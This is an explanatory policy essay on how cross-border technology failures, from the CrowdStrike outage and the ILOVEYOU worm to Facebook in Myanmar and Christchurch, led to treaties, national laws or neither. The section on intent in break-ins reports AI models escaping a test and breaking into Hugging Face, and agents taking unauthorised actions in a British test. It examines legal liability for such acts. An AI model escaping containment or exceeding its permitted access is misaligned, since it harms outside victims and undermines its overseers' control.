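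The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, received final approval in October 2024, three months after the outage, but negotiators had settled its terms in 2023. The British government announced a bill on cyber security and critical suppliers on 17 July 2024, two days before the outage, and introduced it in Parliament in November 2025. Britain's rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector took effect in January 2025 under a 2023 law. The outage did not cause these measures, though it gave their supporters a good example and may have influenced how regulators apply them.

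### Drugs and updates compared

| | Thalidomide | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the market | About four years in West Germany | 78 minutes |
| Could anyone undo the damage? | No; withdrawal only prevented new injuries | Mostly, since nearly all machines recovered, but not the lost time and income |
| Who could fix the fault? | Nobody could make the drug safe in pregnancy; companies and regulators could stop its sale | CrowdStrike could correct the file, but customers had to repair their own machines |
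| Could one country's approval process protect it? | Yes, as the American case shows | Probably not, if it approved only the original product |

Better sharing of information could have prevented many thalidomide injuries, because the drug stayed on sale for months after the first warnings. It would have done little during the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, because the company would have withdrawn the faulty file before an Australian official could understand the problem and call a colleague in Berlin. The correction was a single best effort, meaning that one company's fix served every country, and CrowdStrike had strong reasons to make it quickly.

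Approval before sale would also have worked badly. Microsoft already ran a certification programme for software like Falcon, and CrowdStrike says its new versions passed, along with the files in use at the time. The faulty file came months later and didn't count as a new version. A regulator licensing the software in February 2024 would probably have missed the same hidden mismatch. If officials had to approve each file instead, customers would wait longer for protection against new attacks. Chinese organisations largely escaped the outage because few of them used CrowdStrike, not because a regulator had found the fault.

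This makes the update an awkward case of common-mode harm. Customers chose the product, as the thirty hospitals in the earlier example did, and could decide when to install new versions of the program, but they could not refuse the July file, which an American company sent straight to their machines. One could reasonably call that a cross-border spillover. It would then count only slightly against the claim that spillovers lead to treaties, because two years is a short time for a treaty to follow and most of the known damage was financial.

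Later failures were easier to repair because they happened on the suppliers' own computers. In November 2025 an oversized configuration file crashed servers at Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for many sites. A year later Microsoft's email and office services failed. In *Microsoft Just Relived the CrowdStrike Nightmare. But There’s One Crucial Difference*, Jain describes how the company isolated and restarted its own servers. Customers had less repair work to do, but they were also less able to fix the problem themselves.

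A government could require gradual releases without inspecting every file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to one percent of the machines it eventually crashed, and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a government that cared only about its own hospitals could insist that they receive each update only after foreign customers had tried it. The United States had a similar advantage with thalidomide, because women in other countries were already taking the drug while Kelsey waited for evidence. Not every country can go last, so if many governments made the same demand, they would need to agree on whose machines go first.

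## Did the ILOVEYOU worm bring about the Budapest Convention?

The ILOVEYOU worm spread from the Philippines to computers around the world on 4 May 2000. Eighteen months later, thirty states signed the Convention on Cybercrime in Budapest, the first treaty on the subject. Experts had been drafting the treaty since 1997, so the dates do not support the claim in the Philippine publication Security Matters (2013) that it "arose in response to the infamous virus".

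### From Asia to Washington in a day

The worm arrived as an email from someone the recipient knew, with an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment on a Windows computer sent copies to everyone in the user's Outlook address books, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), testimony for the audit office GAO. The worm also overwrote picture, music and video files and tried to install a program that stole passwords. Offices in Asia opened it first, then offices in Europe. By that evening in the United States, an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports covering more than 420,000 internet hosts.

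Early estimates of the damage ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion. Brock told the US Senate that GAO had no basis for judging the total, because lost working time is hard to price and companies rarely disclose all their losses. Counting emails would not have helped much, since the Veterans Health Administration received seven million and spent about 240 hours recovering, while the Department of Labor spent more than 2,800 hours. A year later, *CyberCrime Treaty* (Paulson, 2001) still put the damage at more than $8 billion without qualification. But governments did not need a better figure to start talking, since nobody denied that the worm had crossed borders.

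### A suspect but no crime

Investigators traced the worm to Manila within days. According to the Voice of America report *Love Bug* (Bickers, 2000), Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old college dropout, admitted that he might have released it by accident. Twenty years later he said he had written it to steal passwords for internet access.

The Philippines had no law against spreading a computer virus. Two weeks after the outbreak, Teves (2000) reported in *Philippines seek cybercrime law* that investigators had hoped to use an existing law, but a senior Justice Department official had ruled that it did not apply to computer crimes. The department dropped the case that August. The United States could not have de Guzman extradited either, because its treaty with the Philippines covers only acts that are crimes in both countries.

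In June 2000 the Philippines enacted an electronic commerce law with prison terms of six months to three years for hacking and spreading viruses. Congress had already been working on the bill, which dealt mainly with electronic contracts. The new law could not apply to anything de Guzman had done in May.

A different attack that year shows how much depended on where the suspect was. In February 2000 a fifteen-year-old in Montreal knocked Yahoo, eBay and other American websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Canada already had a law against this, and its police, working with the FBI, arrested him in April. He later pleaded guilty.

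### A draft from the week before

The Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on computer crime in 1989. In 1996 its committee on crime problems pointed out that online offences cross the borders where police powers stop, and a group began drafting the convention the next year. Governments had already faced the problem that later arose in Manila. In 1995 a student in Buenos Aires, Julio César Ardita, broke into American military and university computers, and the United States could not have him extradited. He eventually travelled there voluntarily and pleaded guilty.

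The Council of Europe published a draft of the convention on 27 April 2000, a week before the worm spread. The draft already covered illegal access to computers, interception, damage to data and disruption of systems. The Council expected to open the treaty for signature in autumn 2001 at the earliest and did so on 23 November 2001, so the worm does not seem to have sped it up. The treaty took effect in July 2004.

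The worm therefore cannot have caused the decision to write a treaty or the choice of its main offences. It probably made the subject more urgent and gave supporters a vivid argument against safe havens. Less than two weeks after the outbreak, the French interior minister warned a Group of Eight meeting in Paris about digital havens for criminals. The worm may also have led some governments to sign the treaty, although the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave governments another reason to do so.

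The worm had little effect on when the Philippines joined the convention. The country passed a full cybercrime law only in 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*, and its Senate approved the treaty in February 2018. The Senate of the Philippines (2018) cited online child abuse as reason enough to improve the country's cybersecurity.

The convention is weak evidence that a single cross-border disaster leads to a treaty. It fits better with a looser version of the spillover claim, in which repeated intrusions from abroad persuade governments over several years that they need each other's help.

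### What members must do

Members of the Budapest Convention must criminalize a common list of acts, including illegal access and interception, interference with data and systems, misuse of hacking tools, and computer-related forgery and fraud. The Council of Europe's *Philippines Cybercrime legislation* (2020) sets this list beside Philippine law. Members must give their police certain powers, such as ordering a company to preserve data for up to 90 days. They must also help one another by keeping a contact point open day and night, sharing evidence and extraditing suspects. A state that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors.

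When states adopt the same offences, they address a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the state that does least. Even if every other country the worm reached had had a perfect law against viruses, none of them could have tried a man who stayed in Manila. In practice the problem is a little less severe, because most offenders do not choose their country for its weak laws. Each state that passes a law therefore makes it possible to prosecute some offenders, even if others remain out of reach.

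The Council of Europe, which promotes the convention, reports that 134 states had brought their criminal law into line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Only 83 states had joined by October 2026. The latest is Kazakhstan, where the treaty takes effect in February 2027 (dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*). The convention's influence extends beyond its members because, according to a Council of Europe leaflet, any country may use it as a model law.

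Passing such a law takes little effort and also protects a country's own residents. Enforcing it is harder when the victims are all abroad, since a government gains little from arresting a citizen who robs only foreigners. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* does not list Russia, where many ransomware gangs operate.

### No duties for software makers

Software flaws, as well as gaps in Philippine law, contributed to the outbreak. Brock found that seven of twenty US agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they used email programs other than Outlook. Science News (2000) reported that the computer scientist Peter Neumann told a congressional hearing that the underlying technology was "riddled with security vulnerabilities". In June 2000 Microsoft released an update that blocked attachments like the worm's and warned users when a program tried to read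 their address books. The update protected people who installed it in any country, regardless of Philippine law.

The convention nevertheless sets no safety duties for software makers. Its drafters were criminal law experts trying to help police work across borders, and few states had software safety rules that a treaty could have harmonised. Governments also needed a treaty less for software safety than for cybercrime. A country can set conditions for software sold on its market, as the EU later did in the Cyber Resilience Act, but it has no such control over someone who emails a worm from Manila.

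### The United Nations convention

Russia initiated a second treaty, at the United Nations. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), Russia wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a convention that deals with hacking and fraud. The General Assembly set up a drafting committee in 2019 and adopted the text without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Russia's wish for an alternative to the Budapest Convention did more to bring about this treaty than any particular attack did.

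By late October 2026, 94 states and the European Union had signed the UN convention, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it does not yet bind anyone. China, Russia and Britain have signed, but the United States has not. When signing opened in Hanoi in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

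### Who intended the break-in?

Both conventions make illegal access a crime only if it is intentional and without right. A worm follows its author's instructions, so a court can look for intent in the author even if he never chose the victims. An AI agent can break into a system without anyone telling it to. In the invented case of the price-collecting agent, the company wanted prices and nobody intended a break-in. A court cannot convict the agent, because it is not a legal person.

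The Budapest Convention makes companies liable for some offences, but only if a human being committed them. Either a person in a leading position must have committed the offence for the company's benefit, or poor supervision must have allowed another person under the company's authority to do so.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawyers have since tried to answer it using the concept of recklessness, which roughly means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. American and British law both apply the concept, but mainly to the damage that follows an intrusion.

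| Offence | What the person must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access, Budapest Convention | Must intend the access | Nowhere |
| Reckless damage, US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Must intend the access | The resulting damage |
| Unauthorised access, UK Computer Misuse Act | Must intend the access and know it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| Unauthorised acts, UK Computer Misuse Act | Must know the act is unauthorised | Whether the act impairs a computer |

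A US analysis published by Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles, argues that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switches off the model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. The analysis cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program did its damage without further instructions from him.

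However, Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. The analysis also cites a case in which Porsche unintentionally damaged a customer's car by sending it an update, but Porsche had meant to access the car. Unlike Morris and Porsche, a company that believes it has confined its agent to a test environment does not intend to access an outside computer. Under the American offence, recklessness about damage matters only if the access was intentional, so prosecutors would have to stretch these precedents to cover such a company.

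No court had ruled on the point when Mondaq published the analysis. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally, but it cannot change what prosecutors must prove. According to The Indian Express, an appeals court found in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken the same act by secretly entering customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the decision offers little guidance on an agent that acts uninstructed.

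In British law, "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which could cover setting an agent to work. But according to a British analysis on Mondaq, recklessness would not seem to apply if the operator didn't know that the agent would act against someone else's computer at all. According to the same analysis, an employer can be liable for an employee who goes rogue, whatever the employer knew, but nobody has tested whether this extends to AI agents.

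These defences may weaken as intrusions become more common. In the British test of July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. If each run carried that risk independently, a company would have about a 99 percent chance of at least one such action in fifty runs. English courts can infer intent when someone foresaw a result as virtually certain. In German law, foreseeing a possible result and accepting it often suffices for intent. The drafters of the Budapest Convention left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country, so two members could treat the same conduct differently without either breaching the treaty.

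Civil claims avoid much of this difficulty. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but does not have to prove that it intended the intrusion. The Indian Express reports that companies are likely to reply that they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what the agent did. A California law stops them from blaming the AI system, though they can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury. Neither cybercrime convention gives a foreign victim a right to bring such a claim.

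### Changing the offence

States could make it a crime to run an agent recklessly, and Australia plans a new offence. A broad law could also catch researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. During the UN negotiations, the CyberPeace Institute argued that offences should require both criminal intent and harm, so that these researchers would be protected. A narrower law could apply only to people who run an agent without reasonable safeguards when they know it can break into computers.

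If only some countries adopted such a law, they would face the same problem as with the Philippines in 2000. Australia could ask the United States to extradite an executive for recklessly running an agent, but extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The existing treaty would still help earlier in the investigation. Investigators who find a break-in do not yet know whether anyone ordered it, so they can treat it as a suspected crime and ask police in the country it came from to preserve the company's records. That could save the logs of who instructed the agent, if the victim notices the break-in in time.

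In December 2024 the Budapest Convention's members decided to set up a working group to study how existing criminal law applies to offences committed using AI. In June 2026 they asked it to present the final study that October, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). Governments are already discussing additions to the newer UN convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and that Russia wants to cover the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want states to show a gap in existing law before they add offences. Intrusions that an AI carries out without being instructed to may be such a gap, but the Chinese and Russian proposals on AI are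 aimed at people who use it deliberately.

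## Why did social media harms lead to national and regional law instead of a treaty?

The two cybercrime conventions target people who attack or misuse computers. Neither sets duties for social media companies whose services carry hatred or violence across borders. Facebook carried both between 2017 and 2019, in Myanmar and New Zealand. Governments responded with voluntary promises, national laws and EU regulations, but not with a treaty on the duties of platforms.

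### Incitement in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission found grounds to investigate senior officers for genocide. The mission also looked at Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the whole internet. About 20 million of the country's 50 million people used the site, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective".

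It is less certain how much violence the posts caused. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", Time magazine reported. The mission was more cautious in its final report, where it called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence and regretted that the company could not provide hate speech figures by country.

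Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit organisation, to review its conduct in Myanmar. BSR interviewed about 60 people there and kept editorial control. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on Facebook's behalf that the company had not done enough before that year. The press treated this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the review gives a different picture.

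Facebook's own figures suggest it could have done more. According to press accounts, it had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. By November 2018, it had 99 reviewers of Myanmar-language posts. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13 percent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, and in the third quarter of 2018 it found 63 percent. These percentages exclude posts it missed altogether.

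The harm was partly contained, because the soldiers, their victims and many of the people who posted were in Myanmar. But the service crossed borders. An American company designed and ran it, with too few people who could read what its users wrote. In treaty bargaining, the victim state usually complains to the source state, but Myanmar's authorities had no wish to complain because, as the UN mission found, they condoned the hatred. The Gambia later sued Myanmar under an existing treaty, the Genocide Convention, but the company could not be sued in such a case because only a state can be a defendant.

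### A massacre on video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast and about 4,000 saw the video before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy elsewhere. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload about 1.5 million copies to Facebook. Its software blocked 1.2 million of them, and the company removed the other 300,000 after they had appeared. Nobody has published how many people saw those 300,000 copies.

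Facebook blocks known videos by comparing new uploads with stored copies. Some users edited this video to defeat the comparison, while others filmed it playing on a television or computer screen, which had the same effect. Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions and began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture.

Video of the Christchurch shooting spread well beyond New Zealand. In May 2022 a man killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack. He wrote that a clip of the Christchurch shooting had helped to radicalise him. A killer's account of his motives is imperfect evidence, but it is more direct than any evidence the UN mission had on the effect of Facebook posts in Myanmar.

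### The Christchurch Call

Two months after the mosque attacks, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call. New Zealand's foreign ministry says the problem "transcends borders and platforms". The Call contains "collective, voluntary commitments" by governments and companies, with no penalty for breaking them. Companies promise to prevent uploads of terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, review how their algorithms spread such material and publish regular reports. Governments promise to enforce their existing laws.

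The United States declined to sign even this, although Britain, Japan, India and Germany did. Euronews (2019) reported that the White House cited freedom of expression. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, thought the decision was probably right, according to First Amendment Watch's *Offensive Speech*. In his view, a government should not encourage platforms to do more than the First Amendment, which protects speech, would let it require. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* replies that the document proposes no official speech codes and requires respect for fundamental freedoms.

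In May 2021, under a new president, the United States joined after all (Psaki, 2021, *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*). The First Amendment had not changed in those two years, so the legal objection was probably not decisive against a voluntary text, though it might well be against a binding one.

The Call led to a protocol for responding quickly to attacks with an online element. During the Buffalo shooting, the streaming service Twitch cut off the broadcast in under two minutes, but a copy on another site drew more than three million views. Voluntary schemes do not bind services that don't join them. Tech Policy Press counted 56 governments and 19 online service providers in the Call. GIFCT, an industry forum where companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material, had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Message boards like 8chan, where the Christchurch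 copies began to spread, have little reason to join either.

The Call's secretariat has moved from the New Zealand and French governments to a private foundation. Its chief executive writes in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026) that many similar forums are under strain and that money and attention have shifted to AI. But governments still use the voluntary approach. In March 2026, EU ministers and companies endorsed a revised crisis framework that no company has to follow (The Brussels Times, *EU outlines tough measures on terrorism-linked online threats to minors*).

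Some binding law also followed the Christchurch attack. Within three weeks, Australia made it a crime for companies to leave such videos online. In 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, but the European Commission had proposed it six months before the attack.

### Platform laws in large markets

Germany had moved from voluntary promises to law before either case drew wide attention abroad. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government they would review most complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In a government-funded test in early 2017, testers reported illegal posts to each service as ordinary users would. YouTube, which Google owns, deleted 90 percent of the posts reported to it, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act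 that summer.

The act covers platforms with more than two million users in Germany and 22 kinds of criminal content, according to ITIF's *Germany’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025). A platform must remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It must also appoint an agent in Germany so that officials and courts have a contact there when the company is abroad. The justice ministry cannot fine a company for leaving a post online until a court has found the post illegal, according to the Library of Congress (2017).

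Later laws deal less with single posts and more with how a platform works. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Britain's Online Safety Act sets duties on illegal content and children's safety. Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts.

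| Law | Largest fine for a company | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, 2017 | €50 million | Telegram fined about €5 million in 2022 for having no proper complaints channel or German agent |
| EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | 6% of worldwide turnover | X fined €120 million in December 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | A pornography company fined £1 million in December 2025 over weak age checks |
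| Australia's minimum age law, 2024 | A$49.5 million | Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by January 2026, according to the government |

The Australian figure counts accounts, and one child may have several or open a new one with a false age. The EU fined X, formerly Twitter, for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstructing researchers. This was the first fine under the EU act and came two years after the investigation opened. The UN mission could only express regret that Facebook had no data on Myanmar, whereas the EU could fine a company for withholding data from researchers.

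The EU act largely replaced Germany's law in 2024. The EU acted partly because its members had begun to write different rules for the same companies. France and Austria had followed Germany with laws of their own. Much the same had happened with rules for chemical plants before the Seveso directive.

### Why there was no treaty

Disagreement over lawful speech is the most familiar explanation. A 1966 UN human rights treaty requires its members to prohibit incitement to racial and religious hatred, but the United States joined with a reservation against restricting free speech. The drafters of the Budapest Convention left out racist material because of the same concern and put it in a separate protocol, adopted in 2003, which the United States has not joined. Even for its members, the protocol deals with prosecuting people who post such material and sets no safety duties for platforms.

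States agree much more about images of child sexual abuse, and both cybercrime conventions make them a crime. Yet governments still left it to national and regional law to decide how platforms should find and remove the images, so disagreement over speech can't be the whole explanation. States could also have worked around that disagreement by writing a treaty like the Digital Services Act, which requires companies to have procedures for dealing with illegal content but leaves other EU and national laws to define what is illegal.

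Most large platforms are American, so the United States would bear much of the burden of strict rules and has reason to resist them. But other states could have made a treaty without it and applied the terms to American companies in their own markets. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, also grew large without a treaty following. Having so few large platforms even helps a regulator, which can protect most users by dealing with about a dozen companies.

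The difficulty of measuring the harm explains less. Facebook counted copies of the Christchurch video within days, but the response was a voluntary pledge rather than a treaty. Australia set its age limit while researchers were still arguing about how much social media damages teenagers' health. A government can legislate at home on disputed evidence without convincing other governments. Doubtful measurements might have delayed treaty negotiations, but none took place.

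Social media harms led to national and regional law mainly because governments could regulate platforms by controlling access to their own markets. Germany did not need American consent to fine Facebook, and the EU could set conditions for operating in a market of 450 million people. Each got most of the benefit of its rules without other countries adopting them, as the United States did when it refused to license thalidomide. In treaty talks, the EU would have had to give up some of its terms to governments that wanted weaker rules or more censorship. If this explanation is right, states with small markets should be the most eager for international action. New Zealand did lead the Christchurch Call, while Germany passed a law. Disagreement over speech helps explain why the Call stayed voluntary.

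### What is left for small states

A country can act alone even if its market is smaller than the EU's. Australia has about 28 million people, and the major platforms obeyed its age limit. Canada has about 40 million, but when it required Meta to pay news publishers in 2023, the company blocked news on its Canadian services instead. Meta earned little from news and did not want other countries to copy the law. So market size matters less than whether the company would lose more by complying or by withdrawing.

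Since 2022, New Zealand officials have been able to order the removal of illegal material, with penalties of up to NZ$200,000, but in 2024 the government abandoned a plan for broader regulation. Amnesty International's *Major cross-sector coalition calls for Government action on online harm* (2026) reports that banks, broadcasters and community groups were still asking that June for an independent regulator that could enforce its decisions. The lack of broader regulation is partly New Zealand's own choice, since nothing prevented it from passing a law. Enforcing a strict law against a reluctant foreign company would have been harder for a country of only about five million people.

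People whose own government takes part in the abuse are worse off. Giving Myanmar's authorities more bargaining power would not have helped the Rohingya, and might have helped the authorities silence their critics. Pressure had to come from outside the country, from the UN, the press or the company's home country.

### How a large market's rule spreads

A company may apply one market's rule everywhere if that costs less than running a separate version of its service for that market. For example, it might give all users a reporting button because a separate version would cost more than offering the button worldwide. But it might limit recommended videos only in the regulated market if doing so elsewhere would lose more advertising revenue than a separate version costs. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect".

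For individual posts, *s* is small because a platform can hide a post in one country and show it in the rest. Under the German act, companies usually checked a reported post against their own worldwide rules first. They removed it everywhere if it broke those rules, and blocked it in Germany if it broke only German law.

Other governments can also copy the law. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2020), from Justitia, a Danish think tank that defends free speech, says its first edition found that the German act had influenced thirteen countries besides the EU. The monitoring group Freedom House rated the internet "not free" in five of them, "partly free" in five and "free" in three. The contents list of Justitia's update includes eleven more countries, among them Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia. Some of these governments would have censored the internet anyway, but the German act gave them a respectable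 model. Justitia could not tell in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) whether the act had greatly changed online freedom in Germany.

A treaty could have required every member to let independent courts review removals, but a government that copies a foreign law can take the deadlines and fines and leave out the court review. Australia's age limit is also spreading country by country. Denmark, Malaysia and Spain have announced similar plans, and France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15.

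### Where it stops

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator ordered X to remove the video. X hid it from users in Australia, but the regulator wanted it removed worldwide. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, reasoning that it would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could watch. The regulator then dropped the case. British prosecutors later said that the teenager who murdered three girls in Southport that July had searched X for the stabbing shortly before he left home. The search does not show that the video caused the murders, but a block limited to Australia could not have affected what he saw in Britain.

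A fine also has little force against a company with no staff or money in the country. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and joined a lawsuit against Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom can ask British courts to block such a site, which protects most British users but leaves the site unchanged for everyone else.

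The American government has also applied pressure. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for over five weeks in 2024, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. His reasons included the court's orders to American platforms and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. In December 2025, weeks after the EU fined X, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and to four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation.

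The pressure has not led the EU to repeal the act. It may still have made officials slower to open cases or led them to set smaller fines, though outsiders cannot easily check this. The EU fined X far more than Ofcom fined 4chan, but X could pay and keep its European business. A small country would face the same threats with much less to offer or withhold in return.

### The AI Act outside the EU

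The EU's AI Act works through market access too. It applies to any company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose systems' output is used there. Suppose an American recruitment firm uses AI to rank job applicants for a bank in Madrid. The Act applies to the firm because the bank uses the ranking, even if the firm never sells its software in Europe. The detailed duties for hiring systems will apply once the Act's rules on high-risk uses take effect.

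The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused in 2025 to sign a voluntary code on how to meet these duties, but it must still meet them.

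Some of these safeguards should spread further than rules on social media posts did. A developer that has tested a model for Europe has already paid for most of the testing, so *r* is close to zero for users elsewhere. It also cannot easily protect a model's weights only in Europe, because one theft anywhere exposes them. Output filters, such as one that blocks sexualised images of real people like those X's chatbot Grok made, may apply only in Europe because *s* is small.

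Other large markets are also writing their own rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) cites China's labelling rules of September 2025 and South Korea's AI law of January 2026, and argues that smaller companies may respond by operating in fewer countries, though it offers little data on how many do. If this is right, a small state that adds its own rules risks losing suppliers. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to use AI rules to promote their national interests and companies to try to capture those rules, so a small state can't assume that EU or Chinese rules will suit it.

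The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as most research before a product goes on sale. If an agent running on an unreleased model in California breaks into a German server, the server's owner could argue that the Act applies because the agent's output was "used in the Union". But that phrase more naturally describes someone in Europe who relies on a result than a victim who never asked for one. If the same agent breaks into a server in Chile, the Act gives Chile no claim. The Act also generally doesn't cover a European company that builds a hiring system only for customers in Kenya, so Kenyan applicants would have to rely on Kenyan law.

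## Which AI failures cross borders by their nature?

A country can keep out a foreign hiring system, but it has no product to ban when a foreign agent breaks into a server. Three questions help to sort AI failures of both kinds:

1. Where does the system, or the person running it, make the decision that causes the harm?
2. By what path does the damage reach people in another country?
3. Could the receiving state block that path at reasonable cost?

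Blocking a foreign AI system is reasonable if the damage the state prevents is greater than the value of what it loses, including everything useful that arrives by the same route. Suppose a foreign chatbot does 5 units of damage a year in a country and gives its users 3 units of benefit. Banning it leaves the country better off. If foreign agents also do 5 units of damage a year, but through internet connections worth 500 units to the country, cutting those connections would leave it much worse off.

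A failure *must* cross borders if its harm normally spreads abroad and the receiving state cannot block it with reasonable effort. It *can* cross borders, but need not, if harm abroad depends on the target or on another state having allowed the product in.

| Failure | Place of the decision | Path abroad | Can the receiving state block it? | Crosses borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital sets dosing software to the wrong unit | The hospital | None | Nothing to block | No |
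| A benefits agency's model flags innocent parents as likely frauds | The agency | None | Nothing to block | No |
| A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | The car, on a local street | Sale of the same car abroad | Yes, by refusing a permit | Can |
| A medical chatbot gives bad advice | The developer's server or a local copy | Sale or download | Mostly, though downloads are hard to stop | Can |
| An agent breaks into a server | Wherever its operator runs it | The internet | Only partly, through better security | Can, if the target is abroad |
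| An AI-written worm copies itself between computers | Every infected computer | The internet | Only partly, through better security | Must |
| Investment funds with similar models sell at the same moment | Fund offices in several countries | Shared markets and lenders | Briefly, by halting trade | Must, when the funds invest abroad |
| A model helps someone make a contagious virus | A laboratory in any country | Travellers | For a time, by closing the border | Must |

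Where an AI system makes its decision does little by itself to determine whether the harm crosses borders. A chatbot may compose its advice on an American server, but a health ministry in another country can still keep it out of hospitals there. An agent that breaks into a computer system may cross a border, but its target may also be in the same country. The Partnership on AI's post on Just Security likewise says only that the harms of agents acting online "can easily cross borders".

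The answer to the third question varies over time and between countries. Some countries, for example, have nobody who can test a chatbot. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods in 2020 and 2021, but only by closing its border to nearly all foreigners, which most states could not or would not do.

### Two failures that stayed at home

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims staff should check. One factor in the model's risk score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was only part of the cause, as officials and courts also read Dutch law as requiring some parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

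The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry, and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The country also opened a public register of the algorithms its government uses.

The scandal probably had some influence on EU law. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, and public bodies must assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. Members of the European Parliament cited the Dutch case when arguing for stronger protections. But the European Commission published its plans for an AI law in February 2020, ten months before the Dutch inquiry reported, so the scandal cannot have prompted the Act. At most it shaped some provisions, which makes it a weaker counterexample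 to the containment claim than Seveso.

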